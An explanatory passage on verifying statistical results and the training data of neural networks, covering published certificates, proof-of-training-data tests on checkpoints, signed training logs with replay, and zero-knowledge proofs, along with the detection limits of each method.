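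These protocols need the supplier to be available for every check. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, replace the exchange with a published certificate. They consider methods that run a long series of queries on the data, each of which may depend on earlier answers. Such a series needs more records because later queries can end up fitted to the quirks of one sample. For k queries, the best methods need a number of records that grows with √k.

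In the simplest case, the certificate is the list of answers. A user reruns the method with these answers to recover its k questions. The questions are fixed before she looks at her own data, so the union bound applies and the number of records she needs grows only with log k. For a million questions and a tolerance of five points, about 3,500 records are enough.

Anyone can check the certificate against their own distribution, and if it passes, the result is valid for that distribution whatever data the publisher used. If the publisher computed the answers from a trimmed file, the check will fail if the trimming changed any answer by clearly more than the tolerance. If no answer changed by that much, the omissions don't invalidate this result. The user needs less data but saves no computing time, since she still has to rerun the method.

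### Proof of training data

A company that trains a neural network may want to prove which data it used. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call this a *proof of training data*. The trainer gives a checker the data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. The checker looks for evidence that training on these data led from each checkpoint to the next.

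Before training, the trainer must compute a hash of the whole data set and use it to generate the network's random initial weights and the order of the records. Changing a single record would produce a completely different order. The trainer therefore cannot finish training and then look for a more acceptable data set that fits the same checkpoints.

A trainer may claim to have used records that it actually skipped. Choi and co-authors detect this through a temporary effect of training, in which a network predicts records it has just seen better than similar records it hasn't seen. The checker measures how much the predictions improved between two checkpoints, both for the claimed records and for a comparison set that the trainer held back. Skipped records should improve about as much as the comparison records, so about 10% of them should fall in the range of the comparison set's lowest tenth.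 If only 5% of the claimed records fall in that range, at most half of them were skipped.

The test was tried on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, with 5%, 50% or 95% of the records in a segment skipped. Using only 1% of the training data, it consistently distinguished segments with skipped records from those without, even when only 5% were skipped. The checks took about 1.3% as much compute as the training. A high score gives only an upper limit on the share skipped, so the checker has to retrain the segment to confirm that records were skipped.

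The opposite omission, in which the trainer uses extra data and leaves them off the list, is harder to detect because the checker has no copies to test. Choi and colleagues found that the prediction test missed such additions completely. Retraining the affected segment did reveal them, because the resulting network differed from the reported checkpoint. But retraining takes a lot of computation, so the checker can do it for only a few segments. If the trainer spread the extra data over most of the run, a few random segments will probably include some. If the trainer put them all in one of 18 segments, a checker who retrains three at random will find them only one time in six. A large addition also makes the network change unusually fast, which helps the checker choose segments to retrain, but a modest addition in a few segments can go undetected.

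After each training step, the program described in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) adds a compact fingerprint of the network and the data to a signed chain of entries, so that nobody can later remove an entry unnoticed. The program also replays a random 1% of the steps to check that they followed the declared procedure. Replay alone catches a trainer who tampers with 299 steps about 95% of the time, and one who tampers with a single step about 1% of the time. The calculation is the same as for random requests against a register.

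In tests, the system detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time the amounts were large enough to meaningfully corrupt a model. For a model with two billion parameters, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The practical version runs on the trainer's own computers and assumes that the trainer cannot alter or imitate a deliberately obscured program there, though a well-resourced company with a strong motive might be able to.

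Cryptographic proofs avoid that assumption. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a checker verify that a computation was done correctly without seeing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which the trainer first commits to its data set and the trained network, and proves that training on the data produced the network. Auditors can later ask questions about the data, and the trainer proves each answer without revealing any records. But *OVIG* (2026) notes that such proofs still take too much computation for routine use in training large models.

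All these methods start from the data set that the trainer commits to. A trainer who removes inconvenient records before committing can train on the rest, pass every check and answer every auditor truthfully. To detect that omission, the auditor needs a register made when the records were created.
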